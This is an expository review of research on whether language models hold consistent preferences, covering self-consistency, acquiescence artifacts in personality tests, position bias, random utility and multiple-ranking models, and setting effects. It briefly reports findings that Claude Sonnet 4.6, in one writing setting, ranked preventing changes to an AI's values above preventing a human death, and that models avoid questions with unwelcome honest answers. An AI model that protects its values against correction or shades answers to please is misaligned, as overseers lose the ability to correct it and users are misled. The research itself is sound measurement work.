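Both results can be true because a model can respond consistently to the wrong feature. Suppose every item offers three descriptions that score 1, 0.4 and 0, and a chooser decides by counting the letters in the objects' names. It makes the same choice each time it sees an item. But the number of letters is unrelated to informativeness, so over many items it picks the best, middle and worst descriptions about equally often and averages 0.47, the same as a random chooser.

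Huynh doesn't know which feature the models followed. An average near the random level doesn't prove that they ignored size, since a model could send very informative descriptions on some items and very poor ones on others. The 95% intervals are about ±0.06, so some of the eight may be slightly better than random.

Six of the eight were base models, and the other two were OLMo and the smallest Qwen3 model, each under only one rule. The three larger instruction-trained Qwen3 models beat random under every rule. The problem may therefore be much smaller in leading models, which Huynh didn't test. The preprint has one author and no human data yet. Of the four kinds of description Huynh tried, only size produced consistent responses to the items.

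Taste has no equivalent of Huynh's formula, since nobody can calculate how funny something is. If a model's picks look random compared with players' picks, it may have a different sense of humor. On the as-if view, even Huynh's base models might prefer something, though not informative descriptions.

### How a habit can look like a personality

Personality questionnaires separate an attitude from a habit of answering by asking about the same trait in opposite directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item, because agreeing suggests more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed item, because agreeing suggests less. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who habitually agrees will agree with both.

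Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models. If F is a model's average answer to forward items and R its average answer to reversed items, on a scale from 1 to 5, then

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

lean = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The lean is the tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Here are two invented respondents:

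| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, with no lean | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither anxious nor calm, but leans toward agreeing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

On the forward items alone, they look equally anxious.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F should have a low R. Among 20,993 people, this was true, with correlations between F and R from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that gave high answers to forward items also tended to give high answers to reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + ρ) / 2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of differences that comes from leaning, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

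Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Excluding these five lowered the models' correlations but left them all positive. Some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain why they leaned toward one end.

Leaning can make a questionnaire look very reliable. Psychologists often judge reliability by whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. If all the items are forward, a model's lean shifts all its scores in the same direction, so the items appear to measure one trait. If half are reversed, researchers flip those answers before scoring. Leaning high then raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the reversed ones, and the apparent agreement disappears.

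Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61. Ten items with that average correlation would score about 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability with a maximum of 1. On balanced questionnaires and tasks, the average correlation was close to zero. The share of reversed items correlated with apparent reliability at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

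This kind of reliability compares answers to different items, while self-consistency compares two runs of the same item. But a habit such as answering 4 to everything can inflate both, because the answers then match across items and across runs.

The 81% to 90% describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that an individual model's answers are mostly habit. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to the differences between them, and leaning could account for all of those differences. This matters for any test of whether models share a profile, because comparing models can't detect a trait they all share equally. Here, though, the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, so there is little sign of a strong shared trait.

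The ten closed models, which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models, had an average lean of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person.

### Can a model repeat itself and still contradict itself?

People don't always repeat their answers, even within one questionnaire. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine models that simulated survey respondents. The researchers all work for Artificial Societies, the company the benchmark is named after. One of the personality questionnaires includes three pairs of identically worded items. People gave the same answer to both items in a pair about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often. Gemma 4 31B gave matching answers 99% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 54% of the time.

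The researchers treat 99% self-consistency as a flaw because they want models to imitate people, who change their answers. People's 73% self-consistency also shows that someone can have an attitude without always giving the same answer, unless more than a quarter of people's answers reflect no attitude at all.

Chidichimo and colleagues checked for contradictions by counting how often a respondent's answers to two opposite statements fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. Agreeing with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" would count, and so would disagreeing with both. People did this about 8% of the time. Someone can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, so these answers aren't always mistakes.

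Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, well above the human rate, but contradicted itself about 21% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B repeated its answers much less often but had a similar contradiction rate, 24%. A high repeat rate therefore doesn't rule out contradictions between a model's answers. Scout's answers weren't purely habit either, because a model that agreed with everything would contradict itself on every pair. A model that picked a side of the midpoint at random would contradict itself on half of them.

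### Checks that separate preference from habit

Reshuffling the options is the easiest check. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows how much a repeat test can miss without it. Qwen 3 8B, judging other models' answers, scored 0.992 for repeating its verdicts. But when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without position bias. The repeat tests also used temperature zero, which makes high scores easier to get. The study recommends that when a judge's repeat score is above 0.95, researchers confirm that neither position wins more than 60% of the time before calling the judge reliable.

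Reversing the question tests whether the model's choice depends on what was asked. In the card game, the researcher could ask for the least funny card. A model that picked the geese as the funniest should then almost never pick them. If it still picks them, it may be choosing the most striking card regardless of the question.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that seventeen models gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers rephrased the questions, but much less consistent answers when "strongly agree" moved from one end of the scale to the other. Meyer and colleagues found that flipping the scale for every item didn't remove the effect of leaning. They suggest flipping it for only half the items, but they haven't tested this.

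A content-free slate shows what the model picks when there is nothing to judge. Huynh removed the objects from each prompt, kept the menu in the same order, and used the model's remaining preferences as a baseline:

score = log(probability with the objects) − log(probability without the objects)

Suppose a model gives "football" a probability of 0.40 with the objects and 0.50 without them, and gives "egg" 0.20 with them and 0.05 without. "Football" is the more likely answer, but it scores −0.22 while "egg" scores 1.39, because including the objects made "egg" four times as likely. Using this correction is a judgment call, and Huynh's three scoring rules produced the same choice of description only about 60% of the time.

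In the card game, a researcher could reveal position habits by replacing the white cards with blanks. Removing only the black card would not isolate those habits, because a model that still picks the geese might rate geese as funny in any sentence, which could be a real preference.

The most demanding check compares a model's choices with a reference from outside the model. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama-3-8B gave identical ratings on all three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet Qwen's ratings were closer to people's. On mathematics answers, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for Llama. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends comparing models' judgments with people's whenever possible, and asking whether a model is any less consistent than the people it replaces.

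Human ratings can show whether a model shares people's taste, but a model might have a taste of its own. Researchers can test for that by using features someone else has labeled to predict the model's choices on new slates. If they think a model picks the geese because it likes absurdity, they can have people rate other cards for absurdity and check whether the model favors the most absurd ones. The topic labels in the card game were a rough version of this test, and they predicted Grok 4's choices much better than GPT-5.2's.

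## Does low self-consistency show that a model chooses at random?

GPT-5.2 repeated its own pick in only about half of the card game's rounds, but a model choosing at random from ten cards would have done so in a tenth of them. Even choices that look exactly like coin flips may not be random. Suppose a researcher shows a model the geese and the tax inspector many times, half the time in each order, and the model picks each card on about half the runs. At least four things could cause this, and they predict different results elsewhere:

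| Cause of the even split | Two runs in the same order match | Two runs in opposite orders match | Choices between other cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is nearly indifferent between two good cards | About 50% | About 50% | Both cards reliably beat weaker ones |
| Heavy noise blurs a single ranking | About 50% | About 50% | Most choices are split, but they lean the way one ranking predicts |
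| The model always picks the same position | 100% | 0% | The same position keeps winning |
| The model switches between several rankings | About 50% | About 50% | The splits don't fit any single ranking |

A model that chose at random would make the same choice half the time on every pair of cards, in either order. Repeating one slate can therefore show that a model chooses by position, but we need comparisons between many options to distinguish the other causes of low self-consistency from each other and from chance.

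### How one ranking produces both close and lopsided choices

In a random utility model, each option has one underlying score. At every choice, the chooser adds fresh random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the noise follows a bell curve. In another common version, the Bradley-Terry model, option i beats option j with probability

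p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the scores. Suppose the geese score 3.14, the tax inspector 2.94 and the groom 0:

| Comparison | Score gap | Split | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geese and tax inspector | 0.20 | 55/45 | 50.5% |
| Tax inspector and groom | 2.94 | 95/5 | 90.5% |
| Geese and groom | 3.14 | 96/4 | 92% |

The ranking and the amount of noise are the same in every row, but a researcher who tested only the top pair would see choices very close to coin flips.

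Researchers can also test the Bradley-Terry model. Score gaps add up, so the first two rows determine the third. If the geese beat the groom only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three results.

How consistently a model picks one option over another depends only on the size of the gap between them relative to the noise. Doubling the noise would turn a 55/45 split into about 52/48 and a 95/5 split into 81/19 without changing the ranking. A higher temperature has much the same effect.

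### The case for one ranking plus noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the main case that language models' choices follow a single noisy ranking. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

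There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers didn't test them all. They fitted scores to an initial set of comparisons, then mostly added pairs whose scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. Their Thurstone model gives each outcome an average score μ and its own amount of noise σ, so that

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

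where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve.

The fitted scores predicted choices on pairs the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for more capable models. More capable models also made more lopsided choices. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. Changing the temperature barely affected the average scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as one would expect if temperature only adds noise to a stable ranking.

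A model with a single ranking can still produce cycles if it only slightly prefers some outcomes to others. If it chooses A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, its three choices will form a cycle about 24% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chooses at random. The weaker models' cycles therefore don't show that those models lacked a ranking. Prediction accuracy, by contrast, can make a model look more consistent than it is. It checks only which outcome a model chose more often, so a second ranking that guided 30% of the model's choices could go unnoticed.

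Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted scores of different models and found that these were more similar between more capable models, which they call utility convergence. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

Some of this convergence could come from better measurement. Suppose the true scores of two weak models have a correlation of 0.8, and so do those of two strong models. If the weak models' fitted scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the strong models' have a reliability of 0.9, Spearman's formula predicts measured correlations of 0.40 and 0.72. The strong models would look much more alike even though their preferences were no closer. Fitting scores to thousands of choices removes a lot of noise, so the effect may be much smaller in practice, but the researchers' similarity measure doesn't correct for it.

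Other researchers have since reused the method. For example, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected ten choices on each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 education scenarios. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of model to choices among 500 items and reported each language model's decisiveness. If P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over another, decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1|, which is 0% for coin flips and 100% for perfectly firm choices.

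Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8% on decisiveness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.7% and Qwen3-14B 65.3%. If the fitted probabilities are right, these models would repeat a choice at least 86%, 73% and 71% of the time on average. Nutter and colleagues say consistency rises with capability, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower than Llama-3.3-70B despite being newer and having about four times as many parameters. Three models are too few to tell whether the trend holds. Training also affects decisiveness, which fell to 41.6% in Llama-3.3-70B after further training on synthetic documents meant to give it a new habit.

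### How balanced ordering can hide a position rule

Showing every pair in both orders stops a position bias from favoring one option. But a model that always answers "B" will then choose each option exactly half the time, so it looks undecided. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare this with a student who marks the first answer on every question without reading it. An examiner who swapped the order of the answers on half the papers would conclude that the student was evenly split between them.

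Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two options and no rule that settled the choice. They collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model, 20 with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so each option received exactly 50% of its answers.

The researchers call a dilemma position-locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. They compared each model's share of locked dilemmas with its concentration index, the average of |2P − 1| over the dilemmas, where P is the share of answers choosing a given option. The index has the same form as decisiveness but uses observed shares. Across the nine models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.986. This largely follows from how they are defined, since a locked dilemma usually has a P near 0.5 and adds little to the index.

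The more informative result came from running the three lowest-scoring models again under different conditions:

| Model | Index at first | Dilemmas locked at first | Index with reasoning enabled | Dilemmas locked with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 100% | 0.63 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.64 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.67 | 17% |

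A model that answers at random will still have some locked dilemmas. "A" wins a majority of 20 random answers 41.2% of the time, and so does "B". The same letter therefore wins in both orders about 2 × 0.412² = 34% of the time, or on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Sonnet 5 had nine locked dilemmas at first, which isn't clearly more than chance, so Won and colleagues treat it as undetermined. The counts for the other two models were clearly above chance.

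Reasoning doesn't explain the whole change. Opus 4.8's index had already risen from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers switched from Anthropic's command-line program to a direct connection, with reasoning off both times. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8 used it on only 17.6% of prompts. Something else about the command-line program, perhaps its built-in instructions, probably contributed. Adding generic agent instructions to the direct connection changed Opus 4.8's choices, but didn't move them toward the ones it had made through the program.

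Mazeika and colleagues had noticed the same behavior, but they argue that a model forced to choose may answer "A" every time because it is indifferent. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, treating order-dependent answers as 50/50 also improved the fitted scores' predictions of other choices.

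The money test is a good way to distinguish the two explanations. If a model is indifferent, making one option much better should break the lock, as it did for GPT-4o, whereas the lock should remain if the model isn't responding to the content.

Indifference is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which locked on all 18 dilemmas but made fairly firm choices on most of them once it could reason. But reasoning might create a new preference, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the model's answers with reasoning are its true values.

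Unusable answers can distort the results too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the *Utility Engineering* method on several sets of outcomes, counts each unusable reply as half a vote for each option. A model that refused every question would therefore look perfectly indifferent. In the position-lock study, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma. The study's original software counted a stray "A" or "B" in these replies as a choice, which made the dilemma look locked.

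### Testing whether one ranking is enough

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers the most direct challenge to the idea that a model's choices come from one ranking plus noise. The researchers tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. The options were labeled with random letters so that a bias toward "A" couldn't consistently favor one item.

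Their test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose option i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time. Then i must beat k at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk)

The three cards in the Bradley-Terry example obey the rule, since 96% is larger than both 55% and 95%.

GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking fits all three choices.

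A few violations will occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues measured how far the win rates fell short of the rule, averaged across all groups of three. They also simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a single ranking fitted to the same data. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. It remained larger when they analyzed each prompt version and each order separately, so mixing different prompts wasn't the cause.

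The shortfalls were often small, though. In these separate analyses, the typical excess over the simulations was 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points on jokes, depending on the model, and 2.6 to 9.2 points on the moral dilemmas. A single ranking may be a useful approximation even if it is false, especially for jokes.

The test also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models obey the rule, including Thurstone's, but this isn't true of the version in *Utility Engineering*, where each outcome has its own σ. Suppose the geese, the tax inspector and the groom have average scores of 2, 1 and 0. The geese and the tax inspector each have a σ² of 0.1, but the groom has a σ² of 9, perhaps because it is very funny with some black cards and dull with others. The geese then beat the tax inspector 99% of the time, and the tax inspector beats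 the groom 63% of the time. The rule requires the geese to beat the groom at least 99% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time.

So a violation doesn't always rule out a single ranking with uneven noise, but a cycle of majorities, like the one with the athlete, does if it is too large to be sampling error. In Thurstone's model with independent noise, the option with the higher average score always wins more than half the time, however uneven the noise is.

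### How many rankings does a model use?

Several perfectly orderly rankings can produce a cycle when a researcher pools the choices. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings on a third of its runs:

- geese, tax inspector, groom
- tax inspector, groom, geese
- groom, geese, tax inspector

The geese beat the tax inspector on two-thirds of runs, the tax inspector beats the groom on two-thirds, and the groom beats the geese on two-thirds. Self-consistency is only 56% on each pair, even though every choice follows from the ranking the model uses on that run.

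Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may work somewhat like this, because they learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values. To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each comparison uses ranking k with probability π_k. The choice is then 50/50 with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores.

They summarize the result as an effective number of rankings:

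effective number = exp(−Σ_k π_k log π_k)

Two rankings used equally often count as 2.0, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that failed the researchers' tests of whether the calculation had reached a stable answer.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
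| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

The number of rankings a model uses can vary by subject. Gemma 4 31B appears to use one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Gemma 3 12B appears to use two for moral dilemmas and one for jokes.

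Several rankings don't always mean several sets of values, either. City populations have correct answers, yet describing the responses of four of the seven models clearly took more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Some of a model's apparent rankings of jokes might similarly come from misunderstanding particular jokes.

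The exact counts may be unreliable. In simulated data with a known number of rankings, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. It also failed when coin flips dominated or when there were many closely similar rankings. The two counts of 4.9 are therefore in the range where the method is least reliable, and close to the maximum of five that it allowed.

The mixture needs only one ranking to describe Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, but the transitivity test rejects a single ranking for the same model and task. Something other than switching between rankings must explain the violations of transitivity. The noise could differ between items, or the model could compare different pairs on different features, such as age in one comparison and occupation in another. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is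 correlated across items.

They also checked whether the mixture predicted choices on held-back pairs better than a single ranking. The improvement was clearest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes. The researchers attribute the result for jokes to the models having close to one ranking, but their own counts show more than one for five of the seven models. The evidence that these models switch between several rankings of jokes is therefore weak.

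Prompts can make one model produce different rankings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate scores for a model's usual assistant character and for six personas, including a slacker and a mathematician, over the same 6,000 tasks. No two sets of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.51. But the model was told to play these personas, whereas Chawla and colleagues claim that a model switches without being told to.

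If models do switch between underlying rankings, low agreement between models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings of whom to sacrifice, but some of their underlying rankings were similar. Some underlying rankings also disagreed between Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, even though their overall rankings were similar.

Suppose two models both use ranking X, which puts the geese above the tax inspector, and ranking Y, which does the opposite. One model uses X on 70% of runs and the other on 30%. Each model repeats its choice between the two cards 58% of the time, but the models agree with each other only 42% of the time, which is less than the 50% expected if both chose at random. They agree this rarely even though they have the same two rankings and differ only in how often they use each one.

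## Do the same preferences appear when the wording or setting changes?

Suppose a model picks the geese over the tax inspector on a hundred identical prompts. It might still pick the tax inspector when the researcher asks which card would get the bigger laugh. Replicates repeat everything except the random draws and sometimes the order of the options, so they test only the narrowest kind of stability. A preference in the ordinary sense should also survive larger changes:

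| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Which card is funnier?" becomes "Which card would get the bigger laugh?" |
| Answer format | The model rates each card from 1 to 10 instead of picking one |
| Setting | The model picks a card while writing a wedding speech |
| Choice to action | The model writes a joke of its own |

The formulas for comparing two models also work for comparing two wordings. If a model always picks the geese under one wording and always picks the tax inspector under another, its self-consistency is 100% under each, but its answers under the two wordings never match.

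### Repeating a prompt and retelling a dilemma

Lee (2026) measured both kinds of stability in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, using 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Some of the questions set two of ten values against each other, such as security and independence. The prompt gave a field (such as medicine or defense), the severity of the stakes and the time available. For each set of conditions, the model wrote five different dilemmas to fit and picked a side in each.

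When Lee repeated a scenario exactly, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Their choices matched across all five stories in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. But five choices are less likely to all match than two, even if the stories make no difference.

We can put the figures on the same scale by counting how many pairs of choices match. If five choices between two options don't all match, they split four to one or three to two, so six or four of the ten pairs match, respectively. Pairwise agreement across stories was therefore between 74% and 83% for the least stable model, and between 82% and 88% for the most stable. Both ranges are below the lowest repeat rate, 91.7%, so new stories changed choices, but much less than the original figures suggest.

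Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed every time, and takes this as evidence of genuine preferences. But with only two options, at least three of five choices always agree, even if the model chooses at random.

The changes in the models' choices may also have been reasonable, because the five stories differ in more than wording. One story about security and independence might involve a minor inconvenience and another a serious threat.

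This working paper has one author, who founded the organization that runs the benchmark and hasn't released the scenarios. The paper reports an interval of three to four weeks before the repeat test, but that can't be right for every model, because two were added in the last two days of data collection.

### Fifty ways to ask the same question

Blumer and colleagues changed only the wording of the question. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model write 50 versions of it. They used 200 pairs of common American first names, 200 pairs of numbers below 1,000 and about 200 pairs of invented city names. They showed each pair in both orders with every wording, which took about 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind of item.

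Averaged over the wordings, all five models favored larger numbers and some of the same kinds of names. They picked the name that was more common among babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75% of comparisons, but the name that was more common in 1960 in only 34% to 42%. They also picked names starting with a vowel over other names 60% to 76% of the time.

Names that are popular now might also share some other feature that models prefer. To check, the researchers paired names that differed in recent popularity but were otherwise as similar as possible. Recent popularity still raised a name's win rate by 25 to 36 percentage points. In the same check for numbers, multiples of 10 won 81% to 85% of the matched comparisons, although they had won only 37% to 52% in the main data. The models' choices clearly follow patterns, but the features that cause those patterns are harder to identify.

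Wording could also produce a preference. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the name that came first alphabetically, but across all 50 wordings it did so only 59% of the time. This wording is arguably a different question, since it can sound like a request to sort the names. Other effects are harder to explain. For example, instructions such as "Please indicate..." tended to push the model toward whichever option it saw first.

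Wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in win rates, depending on the model and the kind of item. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on win rates for numbers and names was too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Wording also affected how well the choices fit a single ranking. In an earlier dataset that compared every possible pair, Blumer and colleagues found the ranking that best fit the choices and counted how many contradicted it. For numbers, only 0.2% did when the model was asked which to put first, but about a third did when it was asked which it "personally" fancied. The model probably sorted the numbers when asked which to put first, so those choices are weak evidence of which numbers it likes.

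### Ratings, choices and longer answers

*STONIC* (2026) tests 35 versions of open-weight models in several answer formats. Each model rates possible responses to a situation one at a time, chooses between pairs of them, and writes its own answer. In one example, a response that didn't rank first in the separate ratings won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

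The study found ten links between the models' ratings and their choices, so the two formats were somewhat related. But the values in a model's questionnaire answers barely predicted the values in its free text. *GYROval* (2026), another benchmark of models' values, reports that the median rank correlation in *STONIC* was 0.04, based on 14 cases.

That figure doesn't rule out a modest relationship. If each correlation compares rankings of ten values, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the median of 14 such correlations would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.22. Errors in labeling the values in free text would also push the correlation toward zero.

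Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared language models' short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Telling people might express honesty and courage, while keeping quiet might express privacy and independence. For the short answers, they inferred a model's values from the action it picked. For the long answers, they asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it favored most, and scored each value by how early it appeared.

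The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated in five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly strengthened the correlation. Long answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with answers containing five.

Some of the mismatch may come from measurement error. OLMo 7B's values varied a lot between repeated long answers, so they could hardly have matched the values in its short answers closely. The list also had 301 values, many of which can't have come up often in 1,360 dilemmas. Spearman's correction would help separate these problems from a real change in values, but it requires knowing the reliability of the short answers as well as the long ones.

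Forced choices can create another kind of mismatch, because a model with no preference still has to pick something. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the size of the apparent gap between a model's choices and the values it endorses depends partly on how researchers ask for its preferences.

### News articles, school essays and Reddit posts

In the highlighting study, a model's picks changed little when the researchers reworded its instruction, but much more when they changed its goal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on a larger scale, using more than 1.2 million choices from five models. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no writing task. The model could reason about the task before choosing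 between two options.

One experiment had models compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of settings. They found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. The share ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

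They also varied the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Tests showing a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of tests would come out significant by chance, so the temperature result is what we would expect if temperature had no effect on the ranking. In a set of 30 tests, three or more would come out significant by chance about one time in five, so the wording result isn't clear evidence of an effect either.

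These percentages measure how often the researchers detected a change, not its size. On the questions of taste, the gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries changed by about 1.9 places out of 15 across settings, compared with only 0.4 on life expectancy and democracy. All five models ranked Global South countries relatively higher when writing a video script and Global North countries relatively higher when given no writing task. The results from a prompt with no stated setting therefore aren't a neutral average of the results from other settings.

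### Can a setting change what a model values?

In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied the *Utility Engineering* method to 50 outcomes, including financial gains, lives saved and nuclear war. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' rankings survived translation, rewording and unrelated text in the prompt, but hadn't varied the model's task.

The overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. On average, an outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50, but for a typical model about 61% of outcomes moved detectably between at least two settings. Some of these moves involved serious trade-offs. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

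The researchers also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's score by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap could be noise, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates. If each estimate had a random error of about 20%, the largest would typically be about 1.6 times the smallest even if the true rate never changed. When the researchers compared two settings at a time, the larger rate was typically 1.55 times the smaller.

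Changing the setting can also change what the model is being asked to do. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, just as a speechwriter might argue for a policy without supporting it. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects.

Sometimes the setting changes the stakes as well. In Lee's study, Grok 4.1 Fast chose power over the competing value 43% of the time overall but 66% of the time in dilemmas about defense. Someone with stable values might also care more about control over people and resources in a war than in a classroom.

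### From choosing to doing

Most of these choices have no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead required twenty models to start doing whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long, such as sorting 20 or 40 words into alphabetical order, or inventing 20 or 40 funny meanings for acronyms. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

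In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model write questions that called for similar answers. Nearly every model strongly preferred these "leisure" questions to the Quora questions. This suggests that a model's free writing can help predict its choices in a different setting.

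The difference might partly reflect style, though, because models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model had written the leisure ones. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The estimated effect implies that they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

How similar the models were also depended on the setting. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of professional work. When the models wrote freely, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative. When they had free time and tools such as web search, some made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

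### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether the outcomes a model chooses also motivate it. Seven models first chose between policies, and between saving lives from different countries, religions and animal species. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' preferences looked very coherent.

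The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
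|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
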